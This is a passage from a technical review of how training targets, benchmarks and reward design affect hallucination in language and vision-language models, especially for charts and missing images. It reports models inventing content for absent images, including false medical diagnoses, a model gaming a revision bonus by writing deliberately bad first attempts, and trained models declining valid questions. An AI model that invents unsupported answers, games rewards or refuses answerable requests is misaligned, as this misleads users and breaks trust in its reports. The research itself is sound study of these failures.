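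There is older evidence that language training also contributes to hallucination. Dai and colleagues examined captioning models before and after an extra round of training that rewards captions for resembling human-written ones. This training raised the usual quality scores for a model called VinVL, but on photographs with unfamiliar kinds of object, it also raised the share of captions with an invented object from 21.2% to 32.1%. In one of their examples, another model, OFA, described a chest of drawers correctly before this training and added a mirror on top afterwards. Mirrors often stand on chests of drawers, so mentioning one is likely to be rewarded when the reward depends on matching what people tend to write.

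Shrinking a photograph to 112 pixels destroys detail that no language model can restore, but an encoder can also pass on details that the language model ignores. In either case, the training target exceeds what the model uses. But if the encoder captures the detail, a developer may do better to train the model to use it than to delete it from the captions.

### Fine-tuning on facts a language model does not know

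A similar problem arises when a language model is trained to answer from memory and the target contains a fact it never learned. Researchers can study this problem more cleanly than the visual one because they can test which facts a model has learned before they fine-tune it.

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) used Google's PaLM 2-S and short factual questions built from Wikidata. They asked the model each question with ten different sets of worked examples and sampled many answers. They classed a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer. They then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

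The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When training stopped at the best point, after five to ten passes over the data, it had learned few of them, and leaving them out made almost no difference. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and they did clear damage. Gekhman and colleagues summarise the results with a formula for accuracy on new questions, in percent:

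accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × *k* − 8.3 × *u*

Here *k* is the number of known facts the model has learned to answer in training, divided by the size of the training set, and *u* is the same for unknown facts. If the set is half known and half unknown, learning the unknown half lowers the score by about 4.2 points. The actual drop for such a set was from 43.0% to 38.8%.

The damage extended to facts the model had known well. After 50 passes over only unknown facts, accuracy on the best-known facts was 55.8%, down from 95.6% at the best stopping point. The damage also appeared, more weakly, on kinds of questions not in the training set. Gekhman and colleagues take this as a sign that the model learns a general habit of answering without a basis.

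Replacing the unknown answers with "I don't know" prevented the decline. At the best stopping point, the model answered 58.7% of the questions and got 61.8% of those right. It therefore answered 36% of all questions correctly and 22% incorrectly, compared with 43% and 57% under ordinary training. After 50 passes, it still got 61.8% of its answers right.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the experiment on newer models and again found a drop, of about 15 points on facts the models had known, but they explain it differently. They taught models made-up facts about names that looked real, such as "Bergadena" for a city, and about random strings of characters. After learning that Bergadena is in Greece, a model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. Random strings caused almost no such mistakes, even with a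 million new facts.

Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts mainly interfere with stored facts about similar things. If the cause were a habit of guessing, both kinds of name should have done similar damage, since the model knew neither. Penalising the model for drifting from its own earlier answers reduced the damage from a 15-point drop to a 2-point drop, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts.

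This weakens the parallel with images. The median of a boxplot is in the picture rather than the model's memory, so there is no stored fact for new ones to overwrite. In addition, the experiments count wrong answers to questions the model used to get right, whereas the problem with undetermined targets is what a model writes when it has no way to get the answer.

### What a model writes when it has nothing to go on

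Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, studied that question directly. They propose that fine-tuning teaches a model one "blind guess" for all the examples it can't work out. If *D* is the set of unfamiliar training examples, each with a question *x* and a target *s*, the guess is the distribution *P* that minimises

Σ loss(*P*, *s*), summed over *D*

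The question *x* doesn't appear in the loss, because the model can't use it. With cross-entropy, the best *P* matches how often each answer occurs among the unfamiliar examples. This is the same result as for the pie chart with three possible totals.

To test this, they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions with answers A to D. In one version, the right answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over the four letters. In the other, the right answers to those questions were always B or C. Both models did well on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's answers approached an even spread over the four letters, and the second's approached half B and half C.

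They then used trivia questions to compare two ways of teaching a model to say "I don't know". One set of training data gave this answer for unfamiliar questions, and the other gave it equally often but regardless of familiarity. Only the model trained on the first set said "I don't know" more often as questions became less familiar. Training data therefore has to use "I don't know" for the questions the model can't answer, or the model learns only how often to say it.

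This is the text experiment that carries over best to images, because it doesn't depend on where the missing information would have been stored. But the model must be able to tell unfamiliar cases from familiar ones. The brackets in *HallE-Control* suggest that a vision-language model can do this to some extent for small objects. It should be easier for a boxplot, because a plain boxplot never shows its individual samples.

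A blanket "I don't know" isn't enough for long answers, since most of them mix facts the model knows with facts it doesn't. For these, Kang, Wallace and colleagues used reinforcement learning with a second model that scores the facts in each answer. The scoring model also has to guess about unfamiliar facts. If its training data came from GPT-3.5, the data included true statements it couldn't verify, and it learned to score such statements highly. When it was trained on samples from Llama 2 7B, the model it was built from, unfamiliar statements were mostly false, and it learned to give them low scores.

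With that second kind of scorer, the share of true facts in generated biographies rose from 47% under ordinary fine-tuning to 64%, and in plot summaries from 45% to 80%. When prompted about the television show *Sam and Friends*, the ordinary model generated false details about a small yellow dog and its owner. The retrained model described the show as a series of short films with puppets, which is vaguer, much as "vehicles" is vaguer than "three limousines". Its outputs still contained at least as many true facts overall, so it avoided the loss of true detail seen with KnowAda.

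### Targets written by a larger model

Larger models now generate many fine-tuning targets, including the chart scripts and captions described earlier. A larger model has learned more facts and often detects more in an image, so its answers can include details that a smaller model has not learned or cannot detect.

Wee and Baghdadi (2024), in *Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis*, tested this with two sizes of LLaMA. Each model answered trivia questions. Wee and Baghdadi kept the correct answers as targets and replaced the wrong ones with "I don't know". They fine-tuned the smaller model on the targets made from its own answers and, separately, on those made from the larger model's answers.

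Training on the larger model's set gave 125% more wrong answers on average. After five passes, for example, wrong answers rose from 426 to 1,134 out of about 17,500 questions. Correct answers also rose, from 6,614 to 7,475. Of the extra questions the model attempted, it got 45% wrong, compared with 6% of those it had attempted before.

The larger model's set contained fewer "I don't know" targets, which would make the smaller model answer more often even if every fact in the set were familiar to it. A fairer test would give both sets the same number of these targets, as Kang, Wallace and colleagues did.

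### Teachers that see more than the student

In distillation, a student model learns to match the probabilities a teacher model gives to each token, rather than a single written answer. A popular recent variant uses the same model for both roles, but gives the teacher extra text, such as the correct solution to a maths problem, while the student gets only the problem. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) measured how much the extra text helps. When an attempt had gone wrong partway through, a small model could still reach the right answer 77% of the time with the reference solution and 37% without it. An unrelated solution did not help.

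The paper also proves that a student trained with the usual loss, *D*(teacher ‖ student), can at best match the average of the teacher's predictions over all the hidden texts consistent with the prompt. Some loss always remains if the teacher's predictions depend on text the student can't see. For the pie chart with three possible totals, the student's remaining loss is ln 3 whether it learns from written targets or from a teacher that is given the total.

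Some methods reverse the divergence and minimise *D*(student ‖ teacher), which can make the student more certain than the evidence allows. Suppose that 80% of pie charts have a total of 100, and 10% each have totals of 10 and 1,000. The teacher sees the total and puts 98% on the right list and 1% on each of the others. With the usual loss, the student gives the total of 100 a probability of about 79%. With the reversed loss it gives about 93%, because that loss heavily penalises putting probability on lists to which the teacher gives low probability. *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) describes this effect in language models, where students also state much higher confidence in words.

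*DAPD* (2026) tested whether missing information or the teacher's quality caused the false confidence. When both sides of the comparison received the same amount of information, the false confidence shrank and performance did not drop, which suggests that the missing information was the cause. *DOPD* (2026) gave the extra text to the teacher alone, the student alone, or both. Giving it to only one of them helped slightly at first, but later performance fell and the student's answers lost variety. Giving it to both avoided these problems, but the student improved less than it did without the extra text.

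Extra information doesn't always do harm. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of this research, reports that the same information hurt models trained to reason at length but helped models trained only to follow instructions. It also describes a 2009 approach in which the teacher's extra information only identifies which examples are difficult and never enters the answer. A training program could use a chart's raw samples in the same way, to find boxplots whose lines lie very close together and give the model more practice on them, without asking it to output the samples.

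A student model that lacks the reference solution to a maths problem can often work it out from the problem, so it can learn part of what the teacher shows. Similarly, a model with better vision may be able to make out boats near the horizon. But no model can recover a boxplot's individual samples from the image, because the plot does not show them.

### How long a target stays suitable

A caption that KnowAda has adapted for one model may be wrong for the next. If a newer model can count the limousines, training it on "vehicles" teaches it to leave out something it sees. Wee and Baghdadi describe the same risk for facts, where training a model to answer "I don't know" to a question it can answer teaches it to withhold what it knows.

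Even models of the same generation fail different questions. Yanuka and colleagues tested three models and found that all three failed only about half of the questions that a given model failed. They list having to adapt the data separately for each model as a limitation, because each model has to answer every question again. Each caption has twelve questions with ten answers each, or about 120 answers.

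Targets limited to what the image determines don't have this problem. The median line in the earlier boxplot is at 3 whichever model reads it, and a better model just reads it more accurately. But such targets can still include details that a given model can't read. Niu and colleagues' fine-tuned models, for example, couldn't read the tenths of a percentage point in the rewritten pie charts.

The image a model receives also depends on the system. If software shrinks a chart from 1,200 pixels to 336 before the model receives it, some digits that were readable in the original file are lost. Training targets should be only as precise as the smaller version allows. If a later system accepts the full-size chart, the targets can include those digits again.

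A developer can avoid much of the rework by keeping one full set of targets that includes everything the image shows and making the vaguer versions from it. When a new model arrives, the developer only has to remake the vaguer versions.

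## What models answer when the image does not contain the answer

The experiments described so far change a model's training and then measure the effect on what it writes. Researchers can also take a finished model, ask it questions whose answers aren't in the image, and count how often it answers anyway. Ideally, the model declines to answer and says that the image doesn't show the answer. This test works even for commercial models whose training data are secret.

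### Questions about things a chart leaves out

Wang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *CHARTHAL*, built a test of 1,062 questions about charts from research papers. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the questions, and people corrected them and threw out the unsuitable ones. The charts answer only 239 of the questions. The other 823 fall into three groups:

- 269 are irrelevant to the chart.
- 344 fit the chart's topic but ask for missing information, such as a year or category that the chart doesn't include.
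- 210 begin with a false premise, a statement that the chart contradicts, and then ask something based on it.

Suppose a line chart shows sales rising every year from 2015 to 2020. A missing-information question might ask for sales in 2022, and a good response is that the chart stops at 2020. A false-premise question might state that sales fell after 2017 and ask for the 2018 figure. A good response points out that sales rose, and may then give the figure.

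The models received only the chart and the question, with no hint that some questions had no answer. GPT-4o graded each response as free of hallucination or not. These are the percentages that passed for seven of the models, all released in 2025 or earlier:

| Model | Irrelevant | Missing information | False premise | Answerable | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 65.1 | 69.8 | 19.0 | 50.6 | 54.2 |
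| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.8 | 52.6 | 49.5 | 58.6 | 49.3 |
| GPT-5 | 23.0 | 30.8 | 16.7 | 67.8 | 34.4 |
| GPT-4o | 27.9 | 36.9 | 6.7 | 54.0 | 32.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 8.2 | 16.0 | 9.0 | 79.9 | 27.0 |
| o4-mini | 11.5 | 12.2 | 1.9 | 67.4 | 22.4 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 13.8 | 26.5 | 0.0 | 41.8 | 21.5 |

A model could read charts well and still fail to notice when information was missing. GPT-5-mini did best on the answerable questions but passed only 16% of the questions about missing information. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open model, passed 70% of the questions about missing information but only half of the answerable ones. Letting GPT-5 reason for longer raised its overall score by just 0.1 points.

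The false-premise scores probably overstate how often models invent answers. Wang and colleagues' grading rule, as worded, requires a response to identify the contradiction, so a model that reads the right value from the chart without mentioning the false statement would seem to fail.

They also tried three published remedies on LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older open model that scored 4.1% overall. The most effective, WoodPecker, uses object detectors to check the model's answers. It raised LLaVA's score to 11.2% but lowered Qwen2.5-VL-72B's to 51.4%.

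The wording of the prompt can matter more than any of this. The prompts in some other chart tests include an instruction to reply "not applicable" if a question has no answer. Wang and colleagues tried two small models on the unanswerable questions from one of these tests, CharXiv, with and without the instruction. Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 76.0% with it and 1.4% without it, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 56.6% with it and 18.0% without it.

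Wang and colleagues left the instruction out of their own test because they concluded that it makes models too ready to abstain. But these figures cover only questions where abstaining is right, so they can't show that a model abstains too much. The instruction may simply make clear that abstaining is allowed. Testing this would require giving the same instruction with answerable questions and counting how many the model wrongly declines.

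### Blurred and partly covered charts

A bad scan or a misplaced label can hide an answer that a chart originally contained. To study such cases, Shin, Sampson and colleagues (2025) created a dataset called CHART NOISe, described in *Losing the Plot*. They started with 100 fairly complex charts and wrote one multiple-choice question for each, in the style of South Korea's university entrance exam. The model has to pick the one false statement about the chart. For a bar chart of exports, one choice might be that exports were higher in 2019 than in 2018.

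Shin and colleagues then damaged the images in ten ways, such as blur, noise and pixelation, at a milder and a stronger level. In separate versions, they covered up to 7% of the image. The table gives correct answers out of 100 for some conditions. The numbers in brackets, which they list only for the ten kinds of damage, count the responses that mentioned poor image quality or asked for clarification.

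| Image | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70 | 76 | 88 |
| Strong Gaussian blur | 45 (16) | 54 (11) | 54 (11) |
| Strong motion blur | 49 (6) | 45 (25) | 77 (0) |
| Strong Gaussian noise | 59 (0) | 68 (0) | 67 (0) |
| Strong pixelation | 55 (0) | 72 (0) | 79 (0) |
| Important areas covered | 60 | 65 | 76 |
| Corners covered | 67 | 69 | 86 |

At the stronger level, the three models together mentioned a problem in 115 of 3,000 responses. Of these, 109 came from the 900 responses to blurred charts, a rate of 12%. For all other damage the rate was about 0.3%, although accuracy often fell there too. (Some of these counts may be wrong. For three of the ten kinds of strong damage, the published entries for Claude and Gemini are identical, including the number of complaints, which suggests a copying error.)

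A model that answers without mentioning that a chart is damaged may still be basing its answer on the chart. Shin and colleagues describe some of the damaged charts as illegible to people, but a question can remain answerable when part of its chart is unreadable. The models still got about half the questions right under strong blur. Some of those answers may have come from what was left of the chart, and others from guessing which statement sounded least likely.

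Blur affects printed labels and numbers as well as lines and bars, and each question gets a single score. The results therefore don't show what a model does when only the text is unreadable.

Each model gave 10 to 12 fewer correct answers when labels and other important areas of the image were covered, compared with 2 to 7 fewer when the corners were covered. Shin and colleagues report that the models often did not mention the covered area and answered from what was still visible.

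### Images that were never supplied

Sometimes there is no image, for example because an upload failed or the user forgot to attach the file. For *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about images and sent them to models without any images. The questions cover 20 categories, from medicine to geography. One asks what type of fracture is visible in "this chest X-ray".

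Researchers counted a response as a "mirage" if it described an absent image without expressing doubt or mentioning that the image was missing. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages for over 60% of the questions on average. When the researchers added instructions of the kind that benchmarks often use, the rate for most models rose to between 90% and 100%.

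Some of the invented details were very specific, such as car number plates and expiry dates. Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image without supplying the images, 200 times for each kind. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common results, but diseases together outnumbered them. The diseases included heart attacks and melanoma, which would need urgent treatment.

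Image generators can do the same. Gangwar (2026) reports in *ChatGPT and Gemini are 'restoring' blank images into creepy, unsettling nightmare-fuel* that both systems produced strange pictures when asked to restore a photograph that nobody had attached. This is an anecdote, with no count of how often it happens.

OpenAI tested several of its models on CharXiv, which was also the source of Wang and colleagues' charts, by removing the images and measuring how often the models answered anyway. It classes such answers as deception, though the test does not show that a model knows the image is missing. The *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) reports a rate of 87% for o3 and 9% for GPT-5 Thinking, which OpenAI had trained to admit when part of a request was missing.

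The improvement did not last. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), from December, gives these rates for the next two models:

| Output rules in the prompt | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Lenient | 34.1% | 54.0% |

A strict prompt might tell the model to output only an integer, which leaves it no way to report that the chart is missing. OpenAI says GPT-5.2 put following the instruction ahead of abstaining. The figures support this only in part. Relaxing the rules narrowed the gap between the two models from about 55 percentage points to 20, but GPT-5.2 still answered more often than the other model when both could say the chart was missing.

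Chart-to-code prompts create a similar conflict because the program needs numbers to run, but in this case a model can write the program and mark the values as placeholders.

GPT-5's results also suggest that a missing chart is easier to detect than a missing detail. In OpenAI's test, GPT-5 answered only 9% of the time when the whole chart was missing, but it failed 69% of Wang and colleagues' missing-information questions. The two tests used different prompts and graders, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

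Anthropic runs a broader test of missing inputs, using 500 prompts with absent attachments or unfilled placeholders. *Honesty & Hallucinations* summarises the results from Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026). The model avoided inventing the missing content 93.8% of the time, compared with 80.8% for Sonnet 4.6, the best earlier Claude model tested. These rates aren't for images alone, since the set includes unfilled placeholders.

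Newer models aren't always more careful about missing information. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) reports that in a test of health conversations, the model asked for more context much less often than GPT-5.2 did.

### Correct answers without the image

A model can correctly answer questions about an image it never received. Asadi and colleagues gave four commercial models the questions from six image and video benchmarks without the images or videos. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their normal accuracy.

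MicroVQA has 1,042 questions about microscope images, with five choices each. GPT-5.1 answered 61.5% correctly with the images and 43.8% without them, compared with 20% for random guessing. Its accuracy without the images fell when the researchers told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess.

They also fine-tuned a small language model on questions and answers about chest X-rays, with every image removed. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat the commercial vision models and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It could also write convincing explanations that referred to findings in the X-rays. Its answers and explanations came from the wording of the questions and the patterns in the answers it was trained on.

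A correct answer given without the image is unsupported for the same reason as a lucky guess at a total that a pie chart doesn't show. An ordinary accuracy score can't distinguish such answers from those based on the image, because it counts both as correct. Asadi and colleagues therefore propose a filter called B-Clean, which removes every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image.

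On MicroVQA, the filter removed 77% of the questions, and GPT-5.1's score on the rest fell to 15.4%. Both figures make the problem look worse than it is. The filter removes any question that at least one of three models answers correctly without the image, so with five choices, random guessing alone would remove about 49% of the questions (1 − 0.8³). The remaining questions are all ones that GPT-5.1 got wrong without the image. If it still relies on the text for some of these when it has the image, it will tend to repeat its wrong answers, which may be why it scored below the 20% expected from chance.

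It is harder to tell whether a model used an image it did receive. *Mirage Probes* (2026) labels responses to questions with images by comparing them with the same model's responses to the questions alone, then tests whether the model's internal activity predicts the label. The comparison is only a proxy, because a model that answers "no fracture" both with and without the X-ray may have ignored the X-ray, or may have used it and the X-ray confirmed the most likely answer.

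### Declining questions that the image does answer

A model that always abstained would be useless, but it would get a perfect score on any test that contains only unanswerable questions. In OpenAI's missing-image test, for example, its rate of invented answers would be 0%.

OpenAI's GPT-5 card also reports results on AbstentionBench, a set of questions that a language model ought to decline, for example because they rest on a false premise. The results are given as recall, the share of questions calling for abstention that the model declines, so a model that declined everything would score 1. GPT-5 Thinking scored 0.53 and o3 scored 0.44.

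Less than a quarter of the questions in Wang and colleagues' test are answerable. A program that always replied "the chart doesn't show this" would pass the irrelevant and missing-information questions and score 57.7% overall, more than any model they tested. Their scores on answerable questions also don't separate wrong answers from refusals, so it isn't clear which kept Qwen2.5-VL-72B to 50.6% on those questions.

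Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, measured both errors. They took 1,000 questions from ten fields, including X-rays, documents and video frames, and showed each one in four versions:

- with the correct image
- with a black image
- with a different image from the same field
- with an image from another field

Another AI model judged the responses using a caption of the image the tested model had received, so a response that accurately described a wrong image didn't count as a mirage. Across ten open models, the mirage rate on the last three versions ranged from 45.0% to 88.2%. After the models were trained to decline such questions, it ranged from 2.9% to 18.1%.

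The training also made models decline questions about correct images. Ahmed and colleagues trained one model four times with the same method, changing only the random seed, and it declined between 3.5% and 25.0% of valid questions depending on the run.

How much this matters depends on how often users ask unanswerable questions. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 questions are unanswerable. A model that answers 60% of those and declines no answerable ones invents 30 answers. If training cuts that rate to 5%, the model invents two or three, but it also declines between 33 and 238 of the 950 answerable questions. Declining 33 might be a good trade for X-ray reports, but someone redrawing charts for a slide deck would probably find 238 intolerable.

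It is sometimes unclear whether a model should have declined to answer. If a model is asked whether a patient has a fracture but is given another person's chest X-ray, the X-ray may show no sign of the mix-up, and the model's answer can be correct for that image. Two people who checked a sample of responses disagreed about 46 of 140 cases in which the model was given a wrong image from the same field, and about 13 of 140 in which it was given a black image.

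### Asking for the data behind a chart

None of these tests is designed to cover requests for hidden chart data, such as the raw samples behind a boxplot. The closest are the missing-information questions in Wang and colleagues' test, but a model can often answer those properly by checking labels, for example when a question is about 2022 and the axis stops at 2020. A boxplot of forty measurements has no visible gap like this, because its box, median line and whiskers are all present. To decline a request for the measurements, a model has to use the fact that boxplots never show most of the individual values. A good score on questions about missing years is therefore weak evidence of how a model would respond to a request for the samples.

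A direct test would be easy to build, because a program can draw charts from known data. One question might ask for the total behind a pie chart with wedges of 20%, 30% and 50%. The right response is that the chart doesn't show it. If a second copy of the chart had "total: 10" printed underneath, the right response would be 10. A model would pass only if it got both right, so a model that always guessed or always refused would fail.

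The test's designers would have to check each chart for incidental clues, such as notches on a boxplot when the question is how many samples the plot summarises.

Chart-to-code prompts would need a separate version, since a model that declines to answer a direct question about the samples might still write forty sample values into a program. For these prompts, the grader would check whether the code presents its numbers as real data or marks them as placeholders.

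### Why the scores don't identify a cause

These tests measure how often a model answers when it should abstain, but they can't show whether it learned to do so from training targets that the image doesn't determine. Companies such as OpenAI and Google don't publish their training examples, and several other causes would produce the same behaviour, including scoring that rewards guessing, discussed earlier, and prompts that allow only a number as the answer.

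Ahmed and colleagues describe a further cause that applies even if every training target is visible in its image. Ordinary training data contain no questions with missing images, so the training loss doesn't depend on how the model answers them. They suggest that the model answers as if it had a typical image for that question. People tend to collect images because they show something noteworthy, which would explain why the invented diagnoses are skewed towards disease.

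Training may also give a model little reason to use the image in the first place. Let *A* be the answer, *Q* the question and *V* the image. Ahmed and colleagues show that the best model that ignores images has an average loss higher than the best model overall by

*H*(*A* | *Q*) − *H*(*A* | *Q*, *V*)

Ignoring the image raises a model's lowest achievable average loss by the amount of information the image adds about the answer once the question is known. Suppose the answer to "Is there a fracture?" is "no" for 90% of the X-rays in a dataset, and the X-ray always shows the answer. A model that reads the images perfectly has a loss of zero. A model that ignores them and gives "no" a probability of 90% has an average loss of about 0.33 nats. The more predictable the answers are from the question alone, the less training penalises a model for ignoring the image.

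A model could learn to report missing images reliably and still invent the individual data points behind a boxplot, because different training examples teach the two behaviors. In OpenAI's figures, abstention can also change quickly between models from the same company, which makes it hard to attribute any one score to a particular kind of training target.

Researchers could isolate the effect of training on targets the image does not determine by training two copies of an open model, one on those targets and one on targets that are visible in the image, and then asking both for hidden data. Both copies would start with whatever the model had already learned, so a consistent difference over several runs would have to come from the targets.

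## Other ways to hold output to visible evidence

Rewriting targets, as Niu and colleagues did, requires a separate rule for each type of chart. A developer can instead keep the original scripts and, for example, change the score that training optimizes, change the form of the answer, or add a check that runs after the model has finished. These methods prevent different kinds of error, and some do not stop the model from inventing data.

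### Scoring the redrawn chart

In reinforcement learning, a model writes its own answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. For chart-to-code generation, software can score each program by running it and comparing the chart it draws with the original image. *CharTide* (2026) describes this as a way to handle the many different programs that can draw the same chart.

A common version, group relative policy optimisation, has the model write several programs for the same image and compares their rewards:

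advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes programs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the model is given the pie chart with wedges of 20%, 30% and 50% and writes four programs, containing [2, 3, 5], [20, 30, 50], [200, 300, 500] and [25, 25, 50]. The first three draw the right chart and score 1 each, while the last scores 0.6. The average score is 0.9 and the standard deviation is 0.2, so the three correct programs each get an advantage of 0.5 and the last gets −1.5.

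Training therefore no longer counts [2, 3, 5] as a mistake when the original script has [20, 30, 50]. But it also doesn't discourage the model from giving a specific total.

The starting model largely decides which total appears. Many training methods add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, with a strength *β*. In the idealised version of this, where *r*(*c*) is the reward for a program *c* and *q*₀(*c*) is the starting model's probability for it, the best trained model gives each program a probability proportional to

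*q*₀(*c*) × e^(*r*(*c*)/*β*)

When two programs earn equal rewards, the second factor cancels and their relative probabilities don't change. If fine-tuning on raw scripts taught the model to use a total of 100 four times as often as a total of 10, it will still do so after reinforcement learning. Without the penalty, chance differences between samples can push the model towards giving the same total on every run, and asking it several times would then no longer reveal that it was guessing.

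A redraw reward helps with the visible errors that come from inventing raw samples. If a model makes up forty samples for a boxplot and their median misses the line, the program loses points. The list [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] redraws the earlier boxplot exactly, so the reward favours short lists like it over long irregular ones. However, the five numbers may still appear in the code under a name like "measurements".

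*ViCo* (Duan, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) defines the task so that a chart's data and source code are a hidden state the model never observes, and its final reward measures only how well the redrawn chart matches the reference. The work aims to help researchers copy a published chart's style for their own data. Values the model invents do little harm in that use because the researchers' real data replace them.

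### What the published rewards compare

Most published systems mix a comparison of pictures with a comparison of details taken from the code, and the details sometimes include hidden values.

*Breaking the SFT Plateau* uses both kinds of reward. The code-based reward gives 40% of its weight to the data values, which must be within 5% of those in the original script. A model that writes [2, 3, 5] loses points if the script has [20, 30, 50]. That is fair for this dataset's pie charts, which print their values. But the reinforcement learning data also include 756 boxplots and 1,510 histograms. Where their scripts list raw samples, the model earns more reward for guessing values close to samples that the image doesn't show. For the other reward, a large vision-language model compares the original and redrawn charts and scores the match out of 100.

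The paper compares the two rewards on the same fine-tuned model, using 22,000 charts for each. The scores come from ChartMimic, a benchmark of charts in the style of research papers. The element score covers text, layout, chart type and colour, and the similarity score comes from an AI judge.

| Reward | Programs that run | Element score | Similarity score | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuning only) | 93.2% | 73.0 | 77.6 | – |
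| Code | 97.0% | 78.1 | 82.7 | 240 |
| Redrawn image | 97.4% | 79.1 | 84.0 | 1,344 |

Ignoring the script's hidden values did not lower the model's results on these scores. The image reward's small lead may not mean much, because the appendix lists lower scores (77.8 and 81.9) for what appears to be the same kind of training. The image reward also took more than five times as much computing. Neither score measures numerical accuracy well, since the element score leaves data out and the judge's instructions give data 20 points of 100.

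*ChartMaster* (Tan, Cao and colleagues, 2025) adds together two measures of similarity between the two charts. The first comes from an image network that compares how the charts look. The second is the number of attributes the charts share divided by the number that appear in either. A separate tool extracts these attributes, such as text, colours and numerical values, from each chart and its code. Numerical values match if they are within 1% of each other.

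Whether this reward penalises hidden values depends on where the tool gets its numbers. Suppose two programs draw identical pie charts, one from [2, 3, 5] and the other from [20, 30, 50], and share seven other attributes. If the tool takes the numbers from the code, the programs share 7 attributes out of 13, for a score of 0.54. If it takes the wedge percentages from the drawn chart, they share 10 out of 10. In Tan and colleagues' tests, either part alone raised the similarity score from 80.9 to about 84, and the two together raised it to 85.1.

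Another design measures the chart's visible statistics after the program has run. *Chart Specification* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2026) does this for boxplots with a reward that compares the minimum, quartiles, median and maximum of each box but not the raw samples. The lists [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] and [1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 4, 5] therefore earn the same reward, just as they lead to the same rewritten target. For ring charts, the system records the wedge proportions.

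He and colleagues don't apply this rule to every chart. When a script draws a curve from a formula, the reward can compare the formula's text with the original. Many formulas can draw almost the same curve over the range shown, so this comparison favours one of them even though the image may not show which was used. Their chart descriptions also have a field for *z* values, which a single view of a 3D scatter plot doesn't determine.

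Their comparison with supervised fine-tuning is striking. Starting from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, they trained on about 3,000 charts:

| Training | Programs that run | Element score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.2% | 52.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 55.7% | 50.6 |
| Reward | 90.2% | 78.4 |

Three thousand charts is a small set for supervised fine-tuning, and *Breaking the SFT Plateau* found that supervised fine-tuning improved greatly with more data. The reward-trained model also wrote 16 attempts for each chart, so it trained on far more outputs. The experiment shows that the reward works well with little data, but not how much of the benefit comes from leaving out the boxplot samples, because no version of the reward included them.

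In a separate test in the same paper, He and colleagues rewarded only the right answer format and a program that runs, so the reward hardly depended on the chart. With this reward, 97.3% of programs ran, more than with the full reward. But the element score reached only 61.2, and on a second benchmark the share of matching text fell from 47.1% to 36.8%.

### How closely the comparison has to look

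A reward can only correct errors that change the score. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (*MM-ReCoder*, 2026) use one reward based on chart type, layout, text and colour, and another from a vision-language model that compares the pictures. The first reward gave full marks to one of their charts even though its labels overlapped. They warn that this reward can also miss inaccurate data points.

They trained the same model with different mixtures of the two rewards. Using only the first reward gave an element score of 84.8 and a similarity score of 78.6. Giving the second reward, the picture comparison, a tenth of the total weight left the element score almost unchanged at 84.3 and raised the similarity score to 83.7. Increasing that weight further made little difference.

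Some ways of comparing pictures are too coarse for charts. *Visual-ERM* (2026) reports that rewards based on DINO, a general-purpose image encoder, under-penalise small but important differences. It replaces them with a trained judge that describes the differences between two images. In *Breaking the SFT Plateau*, similarly, training with a DINO comparison raised the similarity score from 77.6 to 79.8, while training with a vision-language judge raised it to 81.9. Duan and colleagues use software instead of an AI judge to match individual labels, bars and wedges. But in dense scatter plots their software groups the points into one cluster, so it may barely penalise a few misplaced points.

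Tang and colleagues also train their model to look at its own redrawn chart and revise the program. Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model, made charts slightly worse when it revised programs that already ran, lowering the element score by 1.03 points on average. Tang and colleagues' model raised the score by 0.30 points, a small gain. Revision would not correct a wrong total for a pie chart, because the redrawn chart already matches the original.

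In their experiments, the model also learned to write bad first attempts when it got a bonus for improving on them. Only 64.5% of its first programs ran, compared with 96.0% of its second programs.

To discourage invented data with rewards, a developer would have to score more than the picture, for example by deducting points when a program presents values missing from the image as real data. A simple bonus for calling numbers placeholders could backfire, since the model could earn it by adding the word to every chart, including those that print their values. The scoring program would therefore need a record of which values each image shows.

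### Marking positions before giving values

People reading a crowded chart often put a finger on each point in turn. *Visual Self-Refine* (2026) trains a model called ChartVSR to do something similar:

1. The model outputs the pixel position of every data point, without giving any values.
2. Software draws markers at those positions on the chart.
3. The model looks at the marked chart and corrects any markers that are missing, misplaced or on empty space. This repeats until it accepts the markers or reaches a limit.
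4. The model receives the original chart with the final positions and converts them into values.

In one example, the model marks the top of a bar at pixel (541, 458) and then reads the bar's coordinates as 88.0 and 8.9. The training data include correct and deliberately faulty sets of markers, so the model learns to fix mistakes and to stop when there are none.

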